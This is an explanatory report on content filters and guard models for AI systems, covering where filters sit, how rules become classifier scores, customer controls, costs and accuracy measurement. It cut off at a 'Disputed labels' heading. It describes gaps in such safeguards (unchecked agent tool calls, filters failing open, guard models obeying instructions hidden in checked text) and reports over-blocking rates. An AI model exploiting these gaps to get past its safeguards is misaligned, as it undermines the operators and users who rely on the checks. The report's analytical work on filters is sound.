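# Third-party content filters on AI systems: how much they protect and how much they reassure

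## What a content filter is and who runs it

A content filter on an AI system is software that checks what people send to a model, or what the model sends back, and blocks some of it. It is separate from the model that writes the answers. Companies run filters alongside chatbots, image generators, coding tools and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The filters are meant to block hate speech, sexual content, malware and help with weapons.

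Companies variously call content filters guardrails, moderation, safeguards or content safety. "Filter layer" covers all the software outside the main model that inspects requests or answers and acts on the result. Its core is usually a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category such as "allowed" or "not allowed". A classifier that is itself a language model, trained or prompted for this work, is usually called a guard model. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, describes a guard model's only job as judging whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. The model does not chat or complete users' tasks.

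### Filters and trained refusals

Most chat models also refuse some requests without a filter. This comes from training, in which the developer collects judgements about better and worse answers and adjusts the model to favour the better ones, which are sometimes refusals. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) classes this as training-time alignment and filters as external safeguards.

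A trained refusal is part of the model and goes wherever the model goes, and the developer has to train the model again to change it. It is also only a tendency, because the training examples cover a small part of what people might ask. A filter sits around a finished model, so someone can add it, adjust it or switch it off without changing the model. But Ramnauth and colleagues point out that a filter depends on a fixed list of categories and a finite set of labelled examples, and can miss harms that are subtle or in a less common language. They argue for a different kind of control that follows a whole conversation, so they have reason to emphasize these limits. The distinction between filters and training is widely accepted, though. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists classifiers separately from safety training, access controls and later monitoring in describing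 the protections on its Claude Fable 5 model. Together, these protections make up the safety stack.

A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell which layer of the product produced it. This makes it hard to judge a filter from outside, since the filter may contribute little to the product's good behaviour.

### Where a filter sits and what it can do

A customer might ask a supermarket's chat assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question is ordinary and the answer is useful, but a malicious reader could use it to make a harmful gas.

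The first place for a filter is on the request. Amazon's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for Bedrock, the service through which its cloud business, AWS, rents out AI models. Bedrock checks the request against all the customer's rules. If the request breaks one, the user gets a message that the customer wrote in advance, and Bedrock discards the model's work. AWS does not charge for the model in that case, so blocking at this stage also saves the customer money. The supermarket question would probably pass, because nothing in its wording suggests harm.

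The filter also checks the model's reply. Bedrock then returns the reply unchanged, replaces it with the prepared message, or masks sensitive details such as a phone number. Checking the reply is useful because a harmless request can lead to a harmful result. Artificial Analysis gives the example of an image or video generator that produces something inappropriate from an innocent prompt. In the supermarket example, the filter would allow a warning never to combine two products but might block instructions for producing the gas.

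Most chat products show text as the model writes it, but a filter can check a complete answer only after the model has finished writing. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that sends streamed text to users in segments and stops the stream when the filter detects something. By then, the earlier segments are already on the screen. The software company MuleSoft sells a gateway that does not check streamed answers at all.

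A filter can also check the request and the answer together, which helps because some answers look harmless without the question. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic replaced its separate checks on requests and answers with a single "exchange" classifier for this reason. The same system includes a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and works on the model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing an answer. A company that handles only the text going in and out cannot use a probe, because a probe needs access to the running model.

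Once the filter has reached a verdict, there are four main things it can do:

- **Allow.** The customer gets the ordinary answer.
- **Block.** The customer gets a refusal or an error message.
- **Reroute.** The request goes to another model. When a biology question sets off the classifier on Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology; Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a fallback. The supermarket's customer would still get an answer, from a weaker model.
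- **Flag for later.** The filter records its verdict and lets the exchange continue. AWS calls this "detect mode" and recommends it for trying out a filter before switching on the blocking, according to *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Whether a flag leads to anything depends on who looks at the record.

The filter may also sometimes fail to run. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft completes the request without it, and the company that built the application can tell only from an error message in the data returned with the answer.

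### Classifier, threshold, dual use, jailbreak

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defines a classifier as an algorithm that processes a model's inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Microsoft's standard filter, for example, grades text separately for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, rating each as safe, low, medium or high.

Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the grade at which the filter starts to act. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives medium as the default, so the filter blocks content graded medium or high and allows content graded low. A company with an app for crime novelists might raise the threshold for violence to high, and one with a homework helper for children might lower it. Each choice causes different errors, and there are several competing ways to count them. Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary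 for Fable 5 to include a zone of requests that are very likely harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". It accepts blocking these requests so that it misses fewer dangerous ones.

The margin exists largely because of dual use, meaning knowledge or tasks that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of scanning a program's code for security flaws, which a defender does to repair them and an attacker does to break in. The same problem arises in medicine, where scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. In such cases, a legitimate request and a harmful one may be identical word for word. They differ in who is asking and with what authority, and a classifier that sees only text has little evidence of either.

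A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or its filter to permit what it is meant to refuse. For example, if a model normally refuses to write ransomware but someone finds a way of asking that gets it to comply, that request is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests, which makes it much more serious. If a model has a filter, an attacker has to defeat both the model's training and the filter, which is the main technical argument for having two layers.

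### Four parties who may run one

The model's developer is in the strongest position to build a filter because it can retrain the model, train classifiers to go with it, and place probes inside it. But how much of the traffic the developer can see depends on contracts that change quickly. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* terms required customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock to let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic. By October, AWS shared none of this content with Anthropic. It instead kept the traffic for up to 30 days and carried out any human review itself.

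Developers are making similar arrangements with their own customers, under which the company that wrote the filter may never read what it flags. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system the company was then testing, in which automated checks look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer investigates. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar split, in which Anthropic runs the detection while the customer can hold the logs and encryption keys and review the flags. Both companies say they look beyond single requests because serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, each of them unremarkable.

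A cloud host, such as AWS or Microsoft, offers models on its own computers, often from several developers. Requests and answers pass through its systems. It supplies filters, chooses their default settings, and can change them for all customers at once. AWS, for example, updates the models behind its filters automatically and advises customers to keep testing that their settings still work. A host can also limit how much customers change the filters. Any Microsoft customer may adjust the thresholds, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or wholly off. AWS may also suspend a customer's access to a model, which a filter alone cannot do. A host normally cannot retrain another company's model.

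The company that builds the application knows most about what the product is for. In an example from AWS, a bank can have its chatbot block questions and answers involving illegal investment advice, a rule too specific for a general filter. The builder picks the rules and thresholds, writes the message users see after a block, and can compare a flagged request with its own customer records. If it rents the host's filter, it doesn't control the underlying classifier. It can instead run an open guard model on its own machines. Artificial Analysis tested several such models, including ones from Google, IBM and NVIDIA. A builder can also loosen a filter, and it has a commercial reason to do so whenever blocks annoy paying users.

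Outside vendors also sell filtering, as a product or as part of one. MuleSoft's gateway stands between an application and the model it uses. It can send each request to Microsoft's content-safety service for grading and block those that fail before they reach the model. A user's question may therefore involve an application builder, a gateway vendor, a classifier supplier and a model developer, all separate companies. Vendors can stop what passes through their product, but they cannot see inside the model or follow what users do through other channels. The data-analysis company Palantir also belongs in this group. It offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier to block certain applications, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

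People use "third-party filter" loosely for any filter that the developer does not run, including those run by hosts, builders and vendors. In the stricter sense, a third-party filter comes from someone who is neither the developer of the main model nor the customer using it. A filter that a bank builds for itself is therefore not third-party, but one it rents from its cloud host is, unless the host also made the model. The distinction matters for trust because a bank that checks its own chatbot and a vendor that checks it for a fee have different things to lose if the filter fails.

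### Protection and reassurance

Filters are meant both to protect, by reducing the number of harmful acts, and to reassure outsiders, such as customers, regulators, employees and the public, that fewer harmful acts take place. These two purposes are easy to confuse. How well a filter serves each became a public question in March 2026, when a leaked memo by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a rival's safeguards for military work as mostly "safety theater". Amodei soon apologised for the memo's tone, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*.

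A filter can protect people, reassure them, do both or do neither. A bank might run one that stops a lot of fraud and never mention it, which protects people without reassuring anyone outside the bank. A company might publicize a filter that reassures people but doesn't protect them, because most of the uses that worry them never pass through it. A filter left in detect mode does neither if no one reads its records and no one outside knows about it.

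Evidence of protection is poor evidence that reassurance is deserved, and vice versa. To show that its filter protects people, a company needs to know how many harmful acts the filter prevented. A count of blocked requests is only a start, because some of those users meant no harm and others may have found what they wanted elsewhere. To show that reassurance is deserved, the company has to give outsiders a way to check the filter. Outsiders rarely see the traffic, the thresholds or the errors. They mostly see an announcement, and a company with a weak filter can publish much the same announcement as a company with a strong one.

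## How a usage rule becomes a decision to allow or block

A bank might write a rule that its chatbot may explain fraud but not help anyone commit it. The chatbot should then tell a customer how romance scams work but refuse to write a script for running one. A new employee could apply this rule after reading it once, but a classifier only produces a verdict or a number, so someone has to turn the rule into a procedure that produces that output.

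### From the rule to the examples

The first step is to define "help" and "explaining", which overlap because a good explanation of a scam is partly a set of instructions. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for its tests that separates three kinds of message. A "request" asks the assistant to help carry out, plan or produce something harmful. A "depiction" itself contains harmful content. A "benign mention" raises a sensitive topic for purposes such as education, news, fiction or prevention, without seeking to enable harm. The policy bans requests and depictions involving fraud, scams and other listed subjects, and it allows benign mentions. The bank's rule fits this scheme well, but the filter still has to infer what people want from what they type.

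Fraud must then be matched to a category on the supplier's list, and these lists differ a good deal. One of NVIDIA's guard models has 23 categories, including "Fraud/Deception". OpenAI's moderation service has a broader category called "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts. An ordinary scam script fits none of the four harms that Microsoft grades.

To train a classifier, its maker also needs thousands of examples labeled with the right answer. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe making these for a guard model that covers finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia and kept 2,646 after automatic filtering and a vote by three human annotators. For each term, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write harmful prompts. They also turned Wikipedia articles into harmless questions on the same subjects. These matter because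 a classifier that saw the word "fraud" only in harmful examples might learn to block the word. Adding real conversations and older safety datasets brought the training set to 56,653 examples.

Three other language models, each from a different developer, then labelled the examples with one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful". Choi and colleagues kept an example only if at least two models gave it the same label. They discarded a prompt, for instance, if all three models labelled it unsafe but each gave a different harm category. This step removed 4.8% of the specialist examples and made the remaining labels more consistent. It also removed some ambiguous cases, where a rule like the bank's is hardest to apply.

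Some of the remaining labels are debatable too. One prompt labelled "harmful" asks how to carry out arbitrage betting, which means backing every outcome of an event with different bookmakers to lock in a profit. Choi and colleagues note that this isn't always illegal, though many betting platforms forbid it. A bank might be happy for its chatbot to explain it. If the bank buys a filter trained on such labels, the filter will reflect the labellers' opinions, which the bank usually won't have seen.

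Commercial suppliers tell customers less about their examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists synthetic examples, expert labelling and real traffic with identifying details removed. To reduce bias, OpenAI filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which makes the sentence hateful, or a random object such as a blanket, which makes it harmless. A supplier could use similar pairs to train a filter on the fraud rule, such as a request for a scam script and a question about how the same scam works.

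### From the examples to a score

Training adjusts the classifier until its verdicts mostly match the labels. A guard model is a language model, so it produces its verdict the way it produces any text, by giving every possible next word a raw number called a logit. A higher logit means a more likely word. If the answer has to be "safe" or "unsafe", the two logits can be turned into a score:

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

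Here z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of the two words, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Both exponentials are positive, so dividing one by their sum gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks the bank's chatbot to write a message in which a fraudster poses as a grandson who needs money. The guard model gives "unsafe" a logit of 2.0 and "safe" a logit of 0.5. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the score is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82. Another customer asks how to recognize such messages, and the logits are −1.0 and 1.5. The exponentials are now 0.37 and 4.48, and the score is about 0.08. (The logits are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.)

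With a threshold of 0.5, which is the same as choosing the more likely word, the filter blocks the first request and allows the second. With a threshold of 0.9, it allows both, because a score of 0.9 requires the logit for "unsafe" to lead by about 2.2, and for the first request it leads by only 1.5. The bank can therefore adjust the threshold to alter which requests the filter blocks, without changing the policy, the examples or the model.

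A score of 0.82 measures how strongly the model favours one word over the other. It doesn't mean that 82% of such requests are fraudulent. Only a test on labelled traffic can show how often the model is right at that score. The bank then decides separately what to do at each score. OpenAI advises customers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The bank might block requests above 0.9, send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a member of staff, and allow the rest.

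### Filters with fixed categories

Many filters available to application builders come with preset categories. Llama Guard, from Meta, reads a user's message and, optionally, the model's reply. It checks them against 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry body that sets standards for testing AI, and answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories involved. Mozilla.ai, which offers software for running Llama Guard 3, notes on its documentation page *Llama Guard* that this version returns no score. A bank using it would get a verdict but no threshold to adjust. Llama Guard 3 handles text in eight languages, and the newer Llama Guard 4 also handles images.

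Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". With this label, the bank could block controversial content in its public chatbot and allow it in a tool for fraud investigators. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, used the largest of Qwen3Guard's three sizes. That version also identifies the type of harm and whether the main model refused.

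A second version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how this version judges each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, so the application can stop the answer partway. The drawback is that it judges unfinished text, and a fraud warning that begins by quoting a scam message may look much like the scam until the next sentence is written.

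OpenAI's moderation service accepts text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. The bank would have to rely on the "illicit" category, which covers far more than fraud; OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift". OpenAI warns that even a refusal can set off a flag if it discusses harmful content, so the bank's own advice about scams might set one off too. The illicit category works only on text. If a customer submits an image alone, the service doesn't check it for illicit content but still returns a score of 0 for that category, which looks like a clean result.

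The service is also older than the models it now checks. In June 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation still described a moderation model from September 2024, built on GPT-4o. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that customers who rely on particular scores may have to recalibrate after an upgrade.

Azure AI Content Safety, the service behind Microsoft's severity grades, has no category for fraud, so the bank would need its own. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a preview feature for creating and training custom text categories, but the bank would have to supply the definitions and examples. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages and tells customers to do their own testing in others. In a chat, Microsoft applies the four input-side harm checks to the user's latest message, which may mean little without the earlier conversation,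 as with "now write one for his sister."

General filters can also fail on specialist language. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help misleading people about what the asset is worth. A filter that doesn't account for this meaning may allow the request.

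### Filters that read the customer's own policy

Other guard models take the rule as part of the input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy along with each message and reasons about the case before classifying the message. The bank could give it the fraud rule, the exception and a few examples, and change the rule by editing the text. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 takes a shorter criterion and answers yes or no. It can write out its reasoning first.

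Google's ShieldGemma also accepts a guideline from the customer, but its range is narrower. Google trained it mainly on synthetic data, and *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports results for four types of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. It will also classify content against a fraud guideline, but that is outside the uses Google advertises. A later model, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), moderates images.

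This design suits the bank's rule better than a fixed list does, but it makes the bank responsible for the wording. If the policy doesn't mention fiction, a novelist's question about a con artist may be blocked. Artificial Analysis had to write its own policies for all three of these model families, so its results for them depend partly on how well it wrote those policies. A model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the message it is checking. The Artificial Analysis policy for gpt-oss-safeguard includes an instruction never to do this, which is sensible, but the model may not always follow that instruction either.

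Builders can combine the two designs. For example, the fast filter could check everything and pass only the doubtful cases to the slower one. At a 2026 hackathon run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group working on child safety, OpenAI had participants try its fast moderation service together with the slower gpt-oss-safeguard (Tech Coalition, *Initiate 2026*, 2026).

### A classifier for a single offence

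On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Other organisations can apply to use it for free. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. ROOST has an interest in the launch because it makes free safety software and connected the classifier to its own review tool.

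The older method, hash matching, compares an image with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so it cannot recognize a new image. A classifier estimates how likely any image is to be abusive. OpenAI's classifier also indicates whether the image may be AI-generated. OpenAI's general moderation service cannot replace this classifier because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and OpenAI tells developers not to send it suspected CSAM.

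Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. For every 100 images flagged before, reviewers would now see 52, so each flag would be nearly twice as likely to be correct. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools miss. According to ROOST, OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and has not tested it on video.

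This rule is easier to automate than the bank's in one important respect, because an abusive image is abusive whatever reason the user gives for uploading it. Under the bank's rule, whether a message about fraud is acceptable depends heavily on its purpose.

### What the customer can change

On Microsoft's platform, a customer builds a "guardrail" from separate controls. Each control specifies a risk, where to check for it, and what to do if it is found. Checks can run at four points: the user's input, an agent's call to an outside tool, the tool's response and the final output. For models, the customer can either just record the verdict or also block the content, but for agents, blocking is the only option.

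Microsoft's labels for its severity settings contradict its description of how they work. It says the "low" setting flags everything from mild content upwards and "high" flags only the most severe, yet it labels "low" as "least restrictive" and "high" as "most restrictive". A cautious customer who trusted the labels would choose the weakest setting short of turning the filter off. For models it hosts through one of its standard services, Microsoft uses a stricter default for images, low instead of the usual medium.

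Customers use a form to ask Microsoft for approval to turn off the four main harm checks, and government customers have a separate form. Microsoft bases its approval on its judgement of the customer, not on each later use.

A filter can also stop covering part of an application without anyone switching it off. If a customer assigns a guardrail to an agent, it replaces the one on the underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose guardrail checks for violence in the user's input and the final output but not in tool calls. Violent content can then pass between the agent and its tools unchecked. The application can also select a different guardrail for a single text request. So an outsider who learns that a company has a strict guardrail still doesn't know which requests go through it.

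### What an outside supplier cannot see

An outside supplier normally receives little more than a piece of text or an image. It can't use probes or other filters that read the main model's activations, such as one of those compared in *NExT-Guard* (2026), unless the model's operator gives it access.

The filter usually lacks the account's history as well. Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for content filtering, which protects its customers' privacy but leaves the filter with no record of what the same person asked yesterday. Microsoft handles abuse monitoring separately. For the bank, the history could be decisive. A question about how banks verify a caller's identity is ordinary, but it becomes suspicious when the same account asks it about 40 different banks.

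Suppliers also rarely know who the user is. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to their requests, a code that stays the same for each end user. Developers make it by hashing an email address or username into a string that doesn't reveal the original. The code lets OpenAI link requests from the same person, which makes it easier to separate that person's misuse from the rest of the developer's traffic. OpenAI still doesn't learn whether the person is a fraud investigator.

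The bank knows who its users are, at least when they have logged in. It could use Microsoft's option to choose a guardrail for each request, giving its investigators a looser one and everyone else a stricter one. This would make up for some of what the supplier cannot see, but it relies on the bank to identify people correctly and to care about the result.

Suppliers can recover some context by sharing information. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation across platforms.

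### Delay and cost

Microsoft estimates that each guardrail check adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. For a chatbot with one check on the question and one on the answer, the delay is at most about a fifth of a second. Agents can take longer because they may use tools many times. If an agent makes ten tool calls, checking the user's input, every call, every response and the final output takes 22 checks. Run one after another, they add between 1.1 and 2.2 seconds.

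The application can hide some of this delay. Artificial Analysis points out that the filter can check the request while the main model is already working. The delay from checking the answer is harder to hide, because the application may have to hold text back until the filter has seen it. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict adds more delay. The longer wait may be acceptable for a loan application but annoying in a voice call.

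OpenAI offers its moderation service for free but limits how often a customer can call it. Guard models such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard can run on a customer's own machines, but the customer pays for the computing. Suppose a suitable chip rents for $4 an hour. If it handles ten checks a second, each check costs about a hundredth of a cent. If it handles one every ten seconds, each costs about one cent, because the customer also pays for the time the chip sits idle. The same filter may therefore cost far more per request for a small application than for a large one.

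A customer-written policy also adds to the computing. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard is roughly 300 words long, and the model has to apply it to every message, even a ten-word question. Software can save and reuse some of the work on the repeated text, but the reasoning is different for each message, so the customer pays for it every time.

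## How a filter's accuracy is measured

Before choosing a filter, the bank would want to know how often each one is wrong. The usual test is to run the filter on requests that people have already labelled and compare its results with the labels. Each request then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it breaks the rule and whether the filter flags it. In this invented example, a filter checks 1,000,000 requests, 100 of which break the bank's rule.

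| | Filter flags it | Filter allows it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited request | 84 (true positives, TP) | 16 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Permitted request | 9,999 (false positives, FP) | 989,901 (true negatives, TN) | 999,900 |

The common measures all come from these cells:

- Recall is the share of prohibited requests that the filter catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 84 / 100 = 84%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 9,999 / 999,900 = 1%.
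- Precision is the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 84 / 10,083 = 0.8%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, and is high only when both are high: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.016.

Some tests report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is almost useless here. This filter's accuracy is 99%, but a filter that allowed everything would reach 99.99%.

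### When prohibited requests are rare

Fewer than 1% of the filter's flags are correct, even though it has 84% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. An employee checking the flags would read about 120 requests for every real attempt at fraud. This is because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is truly prohibited, is only 1 in 10,000. Legitimate requests are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the 84% of fraud attempts the filter catches.

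If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Better recall would barely improve the filter's precision, which would still be just under 1% if it caught all 100 prohibited requests. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more. At 0.05%, about the share of production traffic that Anthropic says its newer classifiers refuse, the filter wrongly flags about 500 requests, and about 14% of its flags are right. That may be fine if a flag only sends the request to a reviewer, but if a flag locks the account, about six in seven of the people locked out will have made no prohibited request.

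### Choosing the threshold

The bank can work out where to set its threshold from the cost of each mistake. Suppose a request has probability p of being prohibited. If the bank blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of blocking a legitimate request. If the bank allows it, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of letting a prohibited one through. Blocking is cheaper when:

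(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

block when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrong block costs the bank $5 in staff time and a missed scam costs $500, the threshold that minimizes expected cost is 5/505, or about 0.01. If the costs are equal, it is 0.5. A bank that blocks only above 0.9 is acting as if a wrong block cost nine times as much as a missed scam.

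The bank can use the same costs to decide whether a filter is worth having. In the table above, the wrong blocks cost about $50,000 and the 84 stopped scams save $42,000, so the filter loses the bank money. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the wrong blocks would cost about $2,500.

The rule works only if p is a real probability, which means the filter's scores must be calibrated. In a calibrated filter, for example, about 80% of the requests scored at 0.8 turn out to be prohibited. Researchers measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by the filter's confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

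*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the calibration of six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety tests, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The general-purpose models were all overconfident, with calibration errors of 13 to 37 percentage points. These models were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones.

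A standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the gap between the two logits by a constant, T, fitted on labelled data. The request for a message from a fake grandson had a gap of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. With T = 3, the gap becomes 0.5 and the score 0.62. For Hu's models, the fitted values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Scaling doesn't make a filter better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because it doesn't change how the requests rank by score or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

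There is also a catch for anyone who calibrates on a balanced test. A calibrated score of 0.9 on such a test means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is harmful. On the bank's traffic, where permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by 9,999 to 1, the bank has to divide those odds by 9,999. The probability is then about 0.09%, well below the bank's threshold of 1%, so the bank should allow the request. (This assumes that harmful and harmless requests otherwise resemble those in the test.)

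Calibration also isn't enough to decide which verdicts a person should check. For each model, Hu tried sending the half of the items it was least confident about to human review. The error rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 17% to 8% on the remaining items. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, still got 25% of its remaining items wrong, because it was often confident when it was mistaken. The bank's plan to send middling scores to staff would work much better with Gemma than with OLMo.

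### One average for two kinds of error

In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones. Llama flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents, while OLMo allowed a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. Their overall accuracies, 68% for OLMo and 54% for Llama, don't show that the two models tend to make opposite kinds of errors.

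All four guard models wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the general-purpose models, which averaged 33%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy is narrow.

Hu compares the models using a weighted error score, where lower is better. The score weights false alarms by the share of harmless traffic, and misses by the share of harmful traffic and by how bad a miss is. If 5% of traffic is harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, OLMo has the lowest score of the models, 0.12 per item, despite missing half the harmful traffic. Having no filter scores even lower, at 0.05. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo's score rises to 0.36 and having no filter scores 0.50, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scores 0.22. Whether a filter is better than none therefore depends on how common harmful traffic is and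 how bad a miss is.

The largest recent comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), raises the same problem. The researchers ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 items from four public datasets, 54.7% of them harmful. They kept eight types of harm, including violence, hate speech, threats and profanity, and ranked the models by recall because they considered a miss worse than a false alarm. The table gives six of their results. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision, and the last row is calculated for an imaginary filter that flags everything.

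| Guard model | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84% | 46% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77% | 31% | 0.76 |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 25% | 0.73 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 12% | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard | 12 billion | 33% | 11% | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 7% | 0.38 |
| Flags everything | – | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |

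One of the smaller language models had the best recall, 83.97%, and the two largest were near the bottom. But across all 14 models, the correlation between size and recall was weak and statistically insignificant, so this doesn't show that small guards are better. Harsh and colleagues suggest that makers of larger models may set them to avoid false alarms, which fits the table, where the false-positive rate falls along with recall. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect how readily each maker set its model to flag content.

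Qwen Guard's results support this reading. The model ranked first when Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. When they counted the label as safe, recall fell to 46.75%, which would put the model tenth, and the false-positive rate fell from 46% to about 7%.

F1 is supposed to penalize filters that flag too much, but it does this poorly when most of the test examples are harmful. A filter that flagged everything would have a higher F1 score than 8 of the 14 real models.

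Artificial Analysis also used F1 for its headline ranking, averaged over three datasets, but charted recall and specificity separately. It ran each model on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a public chatbot; 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written prompts; and 450 from XSTest, where many harmless prompts contain alarming words. The three datasets count equally, so each XSTest prompt has roughly 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt. The test covered only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the models check answers. Artificial Analysis concludes that no guardrail is best for everyone, and that a social app and a clinical tool should balance recall and specificity differently.

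### What the test set contains

About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, far below the share in the other tests but still 700 times the base rate in the bank example. A filter's F1 score falls as harmful prompts become rarer, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. A filter with 84% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would get an F1 of 0.89 on a test that is half harmful, 0.67 on one that is 7% harmful, and about 0.003 on the bank's traffic.

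Harsh and colleagues' data show how much a filter's measured precision can depend on the cutoff for labelling text harmful. About 85% of their items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that an automated service had scored for toxicity. They labelled items scoring above 0.5 as harmful and also tried other cutoffs. With a cutoff of 0.3, 91% of the whole test was labelled harmful and Qwen Guard's precision was 96.5%. With a cutoff of 0.7, 24% was labelled harmful and the same Qwen Guard verdicts had a precision of 33.8%.

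A filter's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless items are in the test. All of those in Harsh and colleagues' test came from RealToxicityPrompts, and many had toxicity scores just under the cutoff, so a bank's customers would probably set off Qwen Guard much less than 46% of the time. Mozilla.ai's page *Nemotron Content Safety* reports that an NVIDIA guard model wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench, two prompt sets meant to expose excessive blocking. For a newer guard, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 0.1% to 6% on exam questions, scanned documents and diagrams, all of which the company assumes are safe.

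The comparison is rough because these are different models, but the gap is too wide to ignore. Scams come up more often in questions from a bank's customers than in exam questions, so the bank would learn most from testing a filter on its own customers' harmless questions.

### Disputed labels

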